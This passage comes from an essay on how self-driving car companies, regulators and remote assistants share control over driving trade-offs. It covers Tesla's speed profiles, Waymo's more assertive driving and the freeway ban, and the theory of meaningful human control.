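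Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking by the car in front that the car behind must allow for.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8. The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. If B is 10, it rises to 27 metres. If the rear car has to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it needs 47 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

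A car that follows the rule won't run into the car in front as long as that car brakes no harder than B. The guarantee doesn't cover harder braking, so choosing B means choosing how much unusual braking the car may ignore. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set such values. They also considered the most cautious reading of reasonable care, in which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust at all, and rejected it because it would block traffic.

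*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates part of RSS in formal logic, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. People have to decide where to draw that line, which a formula can then apply consistently.

Both proposals came from companies that stood to benefit from official numbers, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong. A developer that meets a public standard is in a stronger position after a crash than one that chose its own.

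### Tesla's rolling stops and speed profiles

In October 2020 Tesla gave some owners a feature that let their cars pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists seven conditions for doing this. The owner had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be going slower than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction had to have a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be good, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

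Many human drivers make much the same calculation, but Tesla had written the law-breaking into its software, with a speed cap and a list of exceptions. The feature ran for about 15 months. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and the day after the second meeting decided to recall 53,822 cars to disable the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

Tesla had chosen, with its owners' consent, to let the car make rolling stops, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) prevailed. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* says the company acted "proactively", but Tesla made the decision the day after meeting with NHTSA. In 2023, again under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars, partly because the software could fail to stop completely or follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

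On October 16, 2025, Tesla brought back a driving profile called Mad Max for its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla advertised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in Hurry, the next profile down, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. It also promoted Mad Max as ideal for drivers who were running late, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025).

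Drivers soon reported that it exceeded speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information but said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). That is correct for a Level 2 car, but it makes the driver responsible for a driving style that Tesla designed.

Tesla has since reduced the driver's control over speed. Owners could previously set a maximum, but the version released in late 2025 replaced that setting with five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, which also affect overtaking and lane changes. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* reports that updates can change how a given profile drives, so a car may drive differently even if its owner keeps the same profile.

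In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, called the old maximum-speed control "an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common but bad solution. He said Tesla was working on using drivers' behaviour to learn what they want. Several owners objected. One wrote that if Tesla wouldn't bring the setting back, it should accept liability for speeding tickets. Another, in Australia, said that incorrect speed zones were his main reason for switching the system off.

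Tesla has so far prevailed over these owners, but others now object too. In September 2026, a Belgian road safety group found that the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels, and that it tried to overtake cyclists where that was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*).

When a driverless Tesla speeds, there is no driver to blame, because no one in the car chose the speed. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the request for an investigation. Three videos are weak evidence of how often the cars speed.

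### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to yield so readily that other drivers took advantage of them. SFist (2025) reported that by June 2025 the cars had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Human drivers commonly do this, though it is technically against the rules.

Waymo had done this on purpose. Chris Ludwick, one of its product directors, told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", and that they had to be for it to expand in San Francisco, because timid cars disrupt traffic (Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He gave the example of a stopped delivery truck. A car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Most human drivers would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

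People on the street disagreed about the change. A regular passenger who had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car was now happy to ride downtown. A man on a crossing was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. One resident didn't want to be stuck behind a car making a full stop on an empty street, but didn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. These individual reactions can't show how most San Franciscans felt.

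In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and spoke through the car's speaker to a Waymo employee, who apologized. They couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. California's new notices have since partly filled that gap. Waymo wouldn't comment on particular violations, so it isn't clear whether the U-turn was another deliberate trade-off or a mistake.

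In this case the company chose to make its cars more assertive and prevailed over objections from some pedestrians and police officers. There was no vote, permit hearing or recall over the decision, even though it affected how thousands of people experienced their streets.

Regulators can still overrule Waymo when they think its cars are dangerous. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

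The department banned Waymo from California freeways by modifying its permit, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Later that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

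There is no evidence that the more assertive style caused these incidents. The cars may have failed to interpret the cones and patrol cars correctly. But the ban shows that a regulator can take cars off freeways within days of an incident, which is much easier than specifying how a car should weigh a minute's delay against a narrow gap.

### Who decides when the car asks a person?

A company that sets the trade-offs also decides when the car should ask a person about them. Waymo introduced its requests for human confirmation at junctions where the traffic lights were out "out of an abundance of caution", and loosened the requirement after the San Francisco blackout. No public authority appears to have set the original threshold for asking or approved the new one.

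Waymo had a good reason to revise it, but a company's losses differ from the public's. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, a car in a quiet side street asked because the answer was worth 8 and the loss from the delay was only 5. That calculation counted the whole loss from a mistake, 1,000. If the company counts only the half it expects to pay for, the answer is worth only 4. The car then goes ahead without asking, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

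A company that fears a single terrible headline may instead count a crash as worse than its actual harm, and have its cars ask assistants for help too often. Assistants cost money, though, so the company has a steady incentive to have the cars ask less as the fleet grows.

A remote assistant has little influence over what the car aims for or what it may not do. She may answer every question correctly and still have no say over the thousands of decisions the cars make without contacting her. Political scientists regard control over which questions come up as a form of power, and here the developer has nearly all of that control.

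This also makes statistics on human help harder to interpret. If Waymo's cars request help less often at dark signals after the update, they may have become better at crossing, or the company may just have raised the threshold for requests.

The developer has the best information about which questions are useful. It can check how often an answer changed what the car did, and it knows that an assistant who receives hundreds of pointless questions will start to answer carelessly. If a city council set the threshold for asking by instinct after a week of problems, it could easily cause another backlog.

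Lawmakers and regulators can still influence which decisions a car refers to a person. German law requires a car to get approval before it breaks a traffic rule, regardless of how confident the developer considers the car to be. A regulator could also have assistants review a random sample of decisions that cars made without asking. If reviewers disagreed with one decision in 10,000, the confidence threshold for asking might be fine, while one in 50 would suggest that the cars should ask more often.

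### When people want different things

Suppose a passenger is late for her train and wants the car to drive at 60 km/h where the limit is 50. Over 5 km, this would save her one minute on a clear road and less in traffic, and the car would carry 44% more kinetic energy into a collision. A Tesla driver can choose to speed with Mad Max switched on, and may get the ticket. A robotaxi passenger wouldn't get one, so it is fair not to give her that choice.

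A rulebook could let the car briefly exceed the speed limit to avoid a collision, while treating the passenger's hurry as a far less important reason to speed.

A passenger may also want to get out where stopping is illegal. At a busy station, the nearest kerb may be a bus stop and the nearest legal space may be 200 metres away. Bindley's regular passenger complained that the cars sometimes waited across the street from the address she had given. Stopping only where it is legal is harder on someone with a heavy suitcase or a wheelchair than on most people.

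The company has an interest in convenient stops because they attract customers. According to the Washington Post, San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, with fines of $65,065, or about $110 each. If a company treats such fines as an ordinary cost, it will sometimes find an illegal stop worth the fine, and parking law no longer strictly limits the car. Most people would accept a stop in a bus lane for a passenger with chest pains, but they might be less tolerant of one that merely saves her a walk.

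The conflict between a company and a city is less obvious, since both want traffic to move. Going round a stopped truck helps Waymo's passenger and the drivers queueing behind her, but the oncoming driver and the cyclist hidden by the truck face more of the risk. Quicker trips also let the company sell more rides with the same cars, so it may accept somewhat more risk than the neighbourhood would.

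Cities have few ways to influence these decisions. In California, state agencies grant the permits. Smith describes local officials as among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. A fire department that spends an hour moving stranded cars, for example, has good evidence about where they shouldn't wait but can't change their software. Smith also argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the companies.

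### How much say should the public and passengers have?

Company control has advantages. Other road users can learn what to expect if every car in a fleet drives the same way, and the developer can correct a driving fault across the fleet with one update. It is also clearer who is responsible. When Tesla lets drivers pick a profile, by contrast, the company and the driver can each blame the other for a speeding ticket.

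The safety record also helps the companies' case. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver, and Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A developer with those results can reasonably doubt that a committee would set the weights better.

But the figures describe the whole system, including its sensors, constraints and choice of streets, so they can't show that Waymo struck the right balance on any one trade-off. They also leave out harms other than injuries from collisions with the car, such as a pedestrian losing trust in a crossing or an ambulance getting stuck behind a stopped car. The school bus violations showed that consistency has a drawback too.

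People's stated wishes conflict, so regulators can't simply follow them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that must kill either a passenger or pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet people preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. Respondents' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 if no law required such sacrifices and 21 if one did.

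A company that asked only its customers would therefore get a different answer from a government that asked citizens, even if they were the same people. This is an argument for letting the public set the rules that protect people outside the car. But a rule that puts people off buying safer cars could cause more deaths than it prevents. The dilemmas in the survey are also extremely rare, and the answers are little help in deciding whether a car should wait another 20 seconds behind a van.

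*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) reports a small simulator experiment on ordinary driving style. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They tended to choose the style they thought was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. This complicates Tesla's plan to infer what users want from their behaviour, because a car that learns mainly from how they drive may learn to drive faster and closer to other cars than they would like as passengers.

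It would make sense to give passengers more control over choices that mainly affect themselves, such as whether to walk farther to a quieter stop. The distance a car keeps from cyclists is different, because cyclists bear the consequences and have no say in the setting. Regulators could set a minimum distance and let companies choose a larger one. They would first need to know what distance the cars keep now, and companies don't publish such settings for most trade-offs.

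## Does this arrangement amount to human control?

Developers set most of a self-driving car's goals and limits, and the staff who respond to its queries work within them. Whether this amounts to human control depends on what "control" means. Companies and their critics have mostly debated the question by arguing over the word "driver".

### Is a remote assistant a driver?

Waymo's argument depends on who is driving from one second to the next. On this view, an assistant is not the driver, because the assistant never operates the brakes and the car does not have to follow the assistant's advice. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), the company says it checks every software release to confirm that the automated driving system (ADS) rejects unsafe paths.

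Philip Koopman, the vehicle safety engineer, disagrees. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a shuttle that follows a fixed path, so the only task is to stop and go at traffic lights. At first a woman on board works two pedals. She mistakes a red light for green, sets off and hits someone, and nobody doubts that she was driving.

Koopman then changes one thing at a time. The woman moves to a remote office, where she has a video feed and two buttons marked "stop" and "go". The shuttle learns to handle most lights itself, and she only watches for mistakes. Next, the shuttle prompts her with "Is this light green or red?" when its confidence is low, and eventually she sees only the shuttles that need an answer. Her answer passes through machine-learning software, but the shuttle still moves practically every time she presses "go". Finally, the company changes her job title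 to "remote assistant" and announces that she doesn't drive. Koopman finds no step, apart from the company's announcement, at which she clearly stopped being responsible for calling a red light green.

The argument applies to her answer but not to the whole drive. Once she stops watching continuously, she can no longer catch mistakes the shuttle hasn't detected, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for them.

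*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes a similar case on a real street in San Francisco. A remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction. A moped rider lost control and fell, but no injuries were reported.

The answer to a cabin check doesn't affect how the car drives, so Waymo's description fits well. Koopman would probably accept that description too, because he applies the word "driver" to people whose advice is likely to change the car's behaviour in a way that matters for safety.

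In Austin, a car passed a stopped school bus after a person wrongly told it "No". Waymo can fairly point out that the software chose the speed and path and was still monitoring the road for people. But the main decision for any driver at that bus was whether to wait, and the person's answer led the car to go. Koopman's description therefore fits this case better. Waymo has called such advice "just one additional input", but Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades.

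A company could settle much of this by replaying the recorded scene in simulation and changing only the assistant's answer. Suppose the car passes the bus in 95 out of 100 replays after a "No" and in 5 out of 100 after a "Yes". The answer then changes the outcome by 90 percentage points, and the person is in effect making the decision. The difference would be zero for a cabin check and for the many requests that Waymo's cars resolve before anyone answers.

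Koopman has also suggested that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. This seems wrong, because an assistant answering a question about a bus isn't supervising the whole drive. His list of roles in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* is more useful. He calls "driver or not" the wrong question and distinguishes three roles. Operators control the vehicle continuously, supervisors must notice trouble themselves, and deciders respond to the machine's requests. A decider has a real but narrow duty to answer carefully.

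The label matters most when someone gets hurt. A victim who claims negligence has to show that a person failed to take reasonable care, while one who claims product liability usually has to show that the product was defective, which Koopman considers harder and more expensive. He accuses the industry of "laundering" human mistakes through software so that every victim has to claim product liability. Koopman says he isn't a lawyer, and he may overstate the importance of the word "driver", since a mechanic who fits brakes carelessly can be negligent without being the driver. But if the law recognised the decider's duty, victims wouldn't have to argue about whether it exists.

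### What makes control meaningful?

Even if everyone agreed on the job title, an assistant could be responsible for an answer and still have very little control. A theory from the ethics of weapons addresses this problem. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but engineers and policymakers had no detailed account of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) provided one and suggested that it could also apply to self-driving cars.

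They point out that a person can be in the loop without having control. Her job may be to press a button whenever a light comes on, with too little information to do anything else. They therefore draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Roughly, whatever leads a person to act must be able to respond to good reasons, and it must be her own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

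Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions for machines. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, across a range of situations, including new ones. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that stops for school buses only because they are yellow would do well in most tests, but it would not be tracking the reason for the rule, which is that children may be crossing.

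The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as a drunk driver who can't control his car when he crashes, but whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. A person who meets the condition is in a position to prevent the harm as well as to answer for it.

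A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is to blame. The same would be true of a company that knowingly set its cars to pass too close to cyclists.

### Holding the wheel without having control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving. They start from Michon's three layers but find them too weak a test of control, since a person could pass it just because the car was following her general plan, even if she didn't understand how it did so.

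The reasons behind a driving action can be arranged on a scale by how close they are to the action. Proximal reasons, such as an intention to steer right, are simple and immediate. Plans, such as getting home safely, are further along the scale, and the most distal reasons are a society's laws and values. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons, and governments supply the distal ones.

The claim that a person can hold the controls without meaningful control comes from their analysis of a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path and drove into it, killing the driver. The steering wheel and brakes worked, so the driver had control in the narrow sense that the car would have stopped if he had braked in time. But the car couldn't act by itself on his intention to arrive alive, because it hadn't detected the lorry. It also failed to detect beforehand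 that he wasn't ready to intervene. If it had, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

People who never touch the controls can also have meaningful control if the car reliably responds to their reasons. A council that lowers the speed limit outside a school may have more control over the speed of automated cars than over that of human-driven ones, because human drivers often ignore the sign. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of an update that makes a vehicle extra cautious, with a low top speed and larger gaps to other traffic. People can also change the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it has a lane to itself. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023)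 applies the theory to roads that automated cars share with other road users.

A delay between command and response doesn't rule out control either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that responds to a driver on Earth after about 14 minutes. On a street, a delay like that would matter little for choosing a destination but would prevent any control over braking.

### Three cars and two conditions

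No authority tests cars against these conditions. The verdicts in this section come from applying the theory, and someone who chose different "relevant people" could reach different verdicts.

A supervised Level 2 car responds to every movement of the driver's hands and feet. But it tracks her wish to arrive safely only if she or the software detects the danger, and both may miss it. Tracing is often weak too, because the driver is responsible for the car while the manufacturer understands the software's limits. Better training and a camera that detects inattention would help with both problems. Without them, the driver may have little meaningful control, even though she has the most direct access to the controls.

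A driverless car with remote assistance can do well on tracking in ordinary traffic, where it follows the passenger's choice of destination, the lawmakers' rules and the developer's trade-offs without fatigue. The Austin incident was a clear failure of tracking. Lawmakers, Waymo and presumably the assistant all wanted cars to wait for children, but one wrong fact led the car to do the opposite. Tracing is uncertain because an assistant may know that her answer matters without knowing how much weight the car gives it, while the engineer who set that weight isn't watching the bus. Waymo could narrow this gap by teaching assistants exactly what the car does after each answer and making a named engineer responsible for that rule.

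With a remotely driven car, tracing is fairly simple, since one trained person steers and knows that she is driving. Tracking is harder. The remote drivers who steered Tesla's cars into a fence and a tree stump surely meant to avoid both obstacles, but they had to work from a video image. If the connection fails, the car can no longer respond to the remote driver.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

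If no one meets the tracing condition, a machine can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term they usually credit to Andreas Matthias's work on machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one can arise without bad intentions. Programmers may know a system's limits but think its use is someone else's responsibility, while the people using it accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do.

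Suppose a car had injured a child after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus. The assistant could truthfully say that she answered one question from an unclear picture, the engineer that the software was designed for assistants who answer correctly, and the manager that both of them followed the procedures.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, in which one person gets too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Tempe prosecution is an obvious candidate, since the safety driver was convicted and Uber was never charged. She had looked away from the road, so she bore some of the fault, but a person can be at fault and still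 carry blame for other people's decisions.

Remote assistants could easily end up in the same position. Koopman warns against blaming every crash on "semi-disposable remote assistants", especially those in another country, and calls it unjust to scapegoat people for a system that was already unsafe. This is in some tension with his view that they are drivers. Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* presents an argument that if a statute named the remote driver as the operator, that person could be held responsible for traffic offences and face criminal charges. The company could also remain liable, since employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. Calling assistants drivers might therefore help victims but expose the assistants to prosecution for mistakes that poor video or a rushed shift made likely. A duty of care that victims could enforce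 directly against the company would avoid much of that risk.

One reply to the responsibility gap is to make a company liable by law, as Germany does with a vehicle's keeper. A company can pay compensation and lose its permit, and nobody has to prove what an engineer was thinking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some kinds of liability require only a causal link. But they object that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise, so assigning it to someone without control would be unfair and hard to enforce. For most road crashes, though, compensation and prevention probably matter more than finding an individual to punish. Company liability serves both if the company has to pay enough to make it fix the problem.

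A second reply is that people can have stronger control through design than through driving. An engineer who raises the minimum distance to cyclists changes how every car in the fleet passes them, including at three in the morning, when a human driver would be tired. This argument is good for situations the engineer foresaw but much weaker for unforeseen ones. It also doesn't settle which people should have the control.

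### Whose reasons count, and can anyone measure control?

The theory has its own problems, starting with the word "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should obey all the traffic rules and respect some unwritten conventions, but people disagree about which conventions, such as rolling stops, it should respect. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a restatement of the theory, acknowledges that tracking is "not value neutral". A company could exploit this by counting only itself and its passengers as relevant, and then report excellent tracking.

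In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, and not just what people want. If a driver in a hurry wants to speed through a village, the car isn't better controlled for obeying her. Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory can't be neutral between moral philosophies. Many consequentialists think that everyone has the same basic reasons, such as to reduce suffering. If they are right, the driver's reasons don't differ from the engineer's in the way the theory requires, so tracking can't help show which of them is responsible.

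Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree, which makes them more practical but means they have to be measured. Researchers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, have tried several ways of doing this. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) examined how Tesla users perceived their cars. Under this approach, if a driver wants a smooth lane change, the car passes if the driver finds the lane change smooth enough. The weakness is that people can feel comfortable in a car that has missed a hazard.

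Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, used interviews with Tesla drivers and concluded that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving Beta fully met the conditions. Tracking suffered in glare, in bad weather and where lane markings had faded, and some cars braked for obstacles that weren't there. On tracing, drivers readily accepted responsibility, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Yet some put weights on the steering wheel to defeat the check that their hands were on it. Drivers remained more prepared to intervene when using the Beta software because they trusted it less. Suryana proposes that people will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous, which is hard to reconcile with the product's aim of making driving more relaxing.

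Interviews depend on what people remember and admit, so researchers have also measured behaviour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studied drivers in a simulator as they faced safety-critical situations while overtaking on a two-lane road. The car controlled its speed and shared the steering with the driver. The study compared two ways of dividing control between them, using driving measurements, questionnaires and drivers' comments. Suryana reports that such data can capture parts of tracking in particular events, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone, since a record of a driver pulling against the car's steering doesn't show whether she thought the outcome was her responsibility.

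Other work tries to build tracking into the car. Suryana developed a method that scores possible trajectories by how well they serve several people's reasons, with an extra term for balance between those people. In a made-up example, one way of overtaking a cyclist might score 0.9 for the passenger and 0.3 for the cyclist, while another might score 0.6 for both. The averages are equal, but the balance term would favour the second. Somebody still has to choose the reasons and decide how much weight to give balance.

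*CARE Drive* (2026) offers a framework for testing whether vision-language models respond to human reasons when making driving decisions. A good test must change the reason but keep the scene the same, as the paired instructions in *Language2Drive* did. By that test, a model that drives well but barely reacts to opposite instructions hardly tracks the passenger's reasons.

Suryana predicts that nobody will ever call a system "fully under meaningful human control". These studies deal with people in the car or with the driving software. Researchers could study remote assistants in a similar way by asking them what they expect the car to do after each answer they give it, then comparing those expectations with what the car does.
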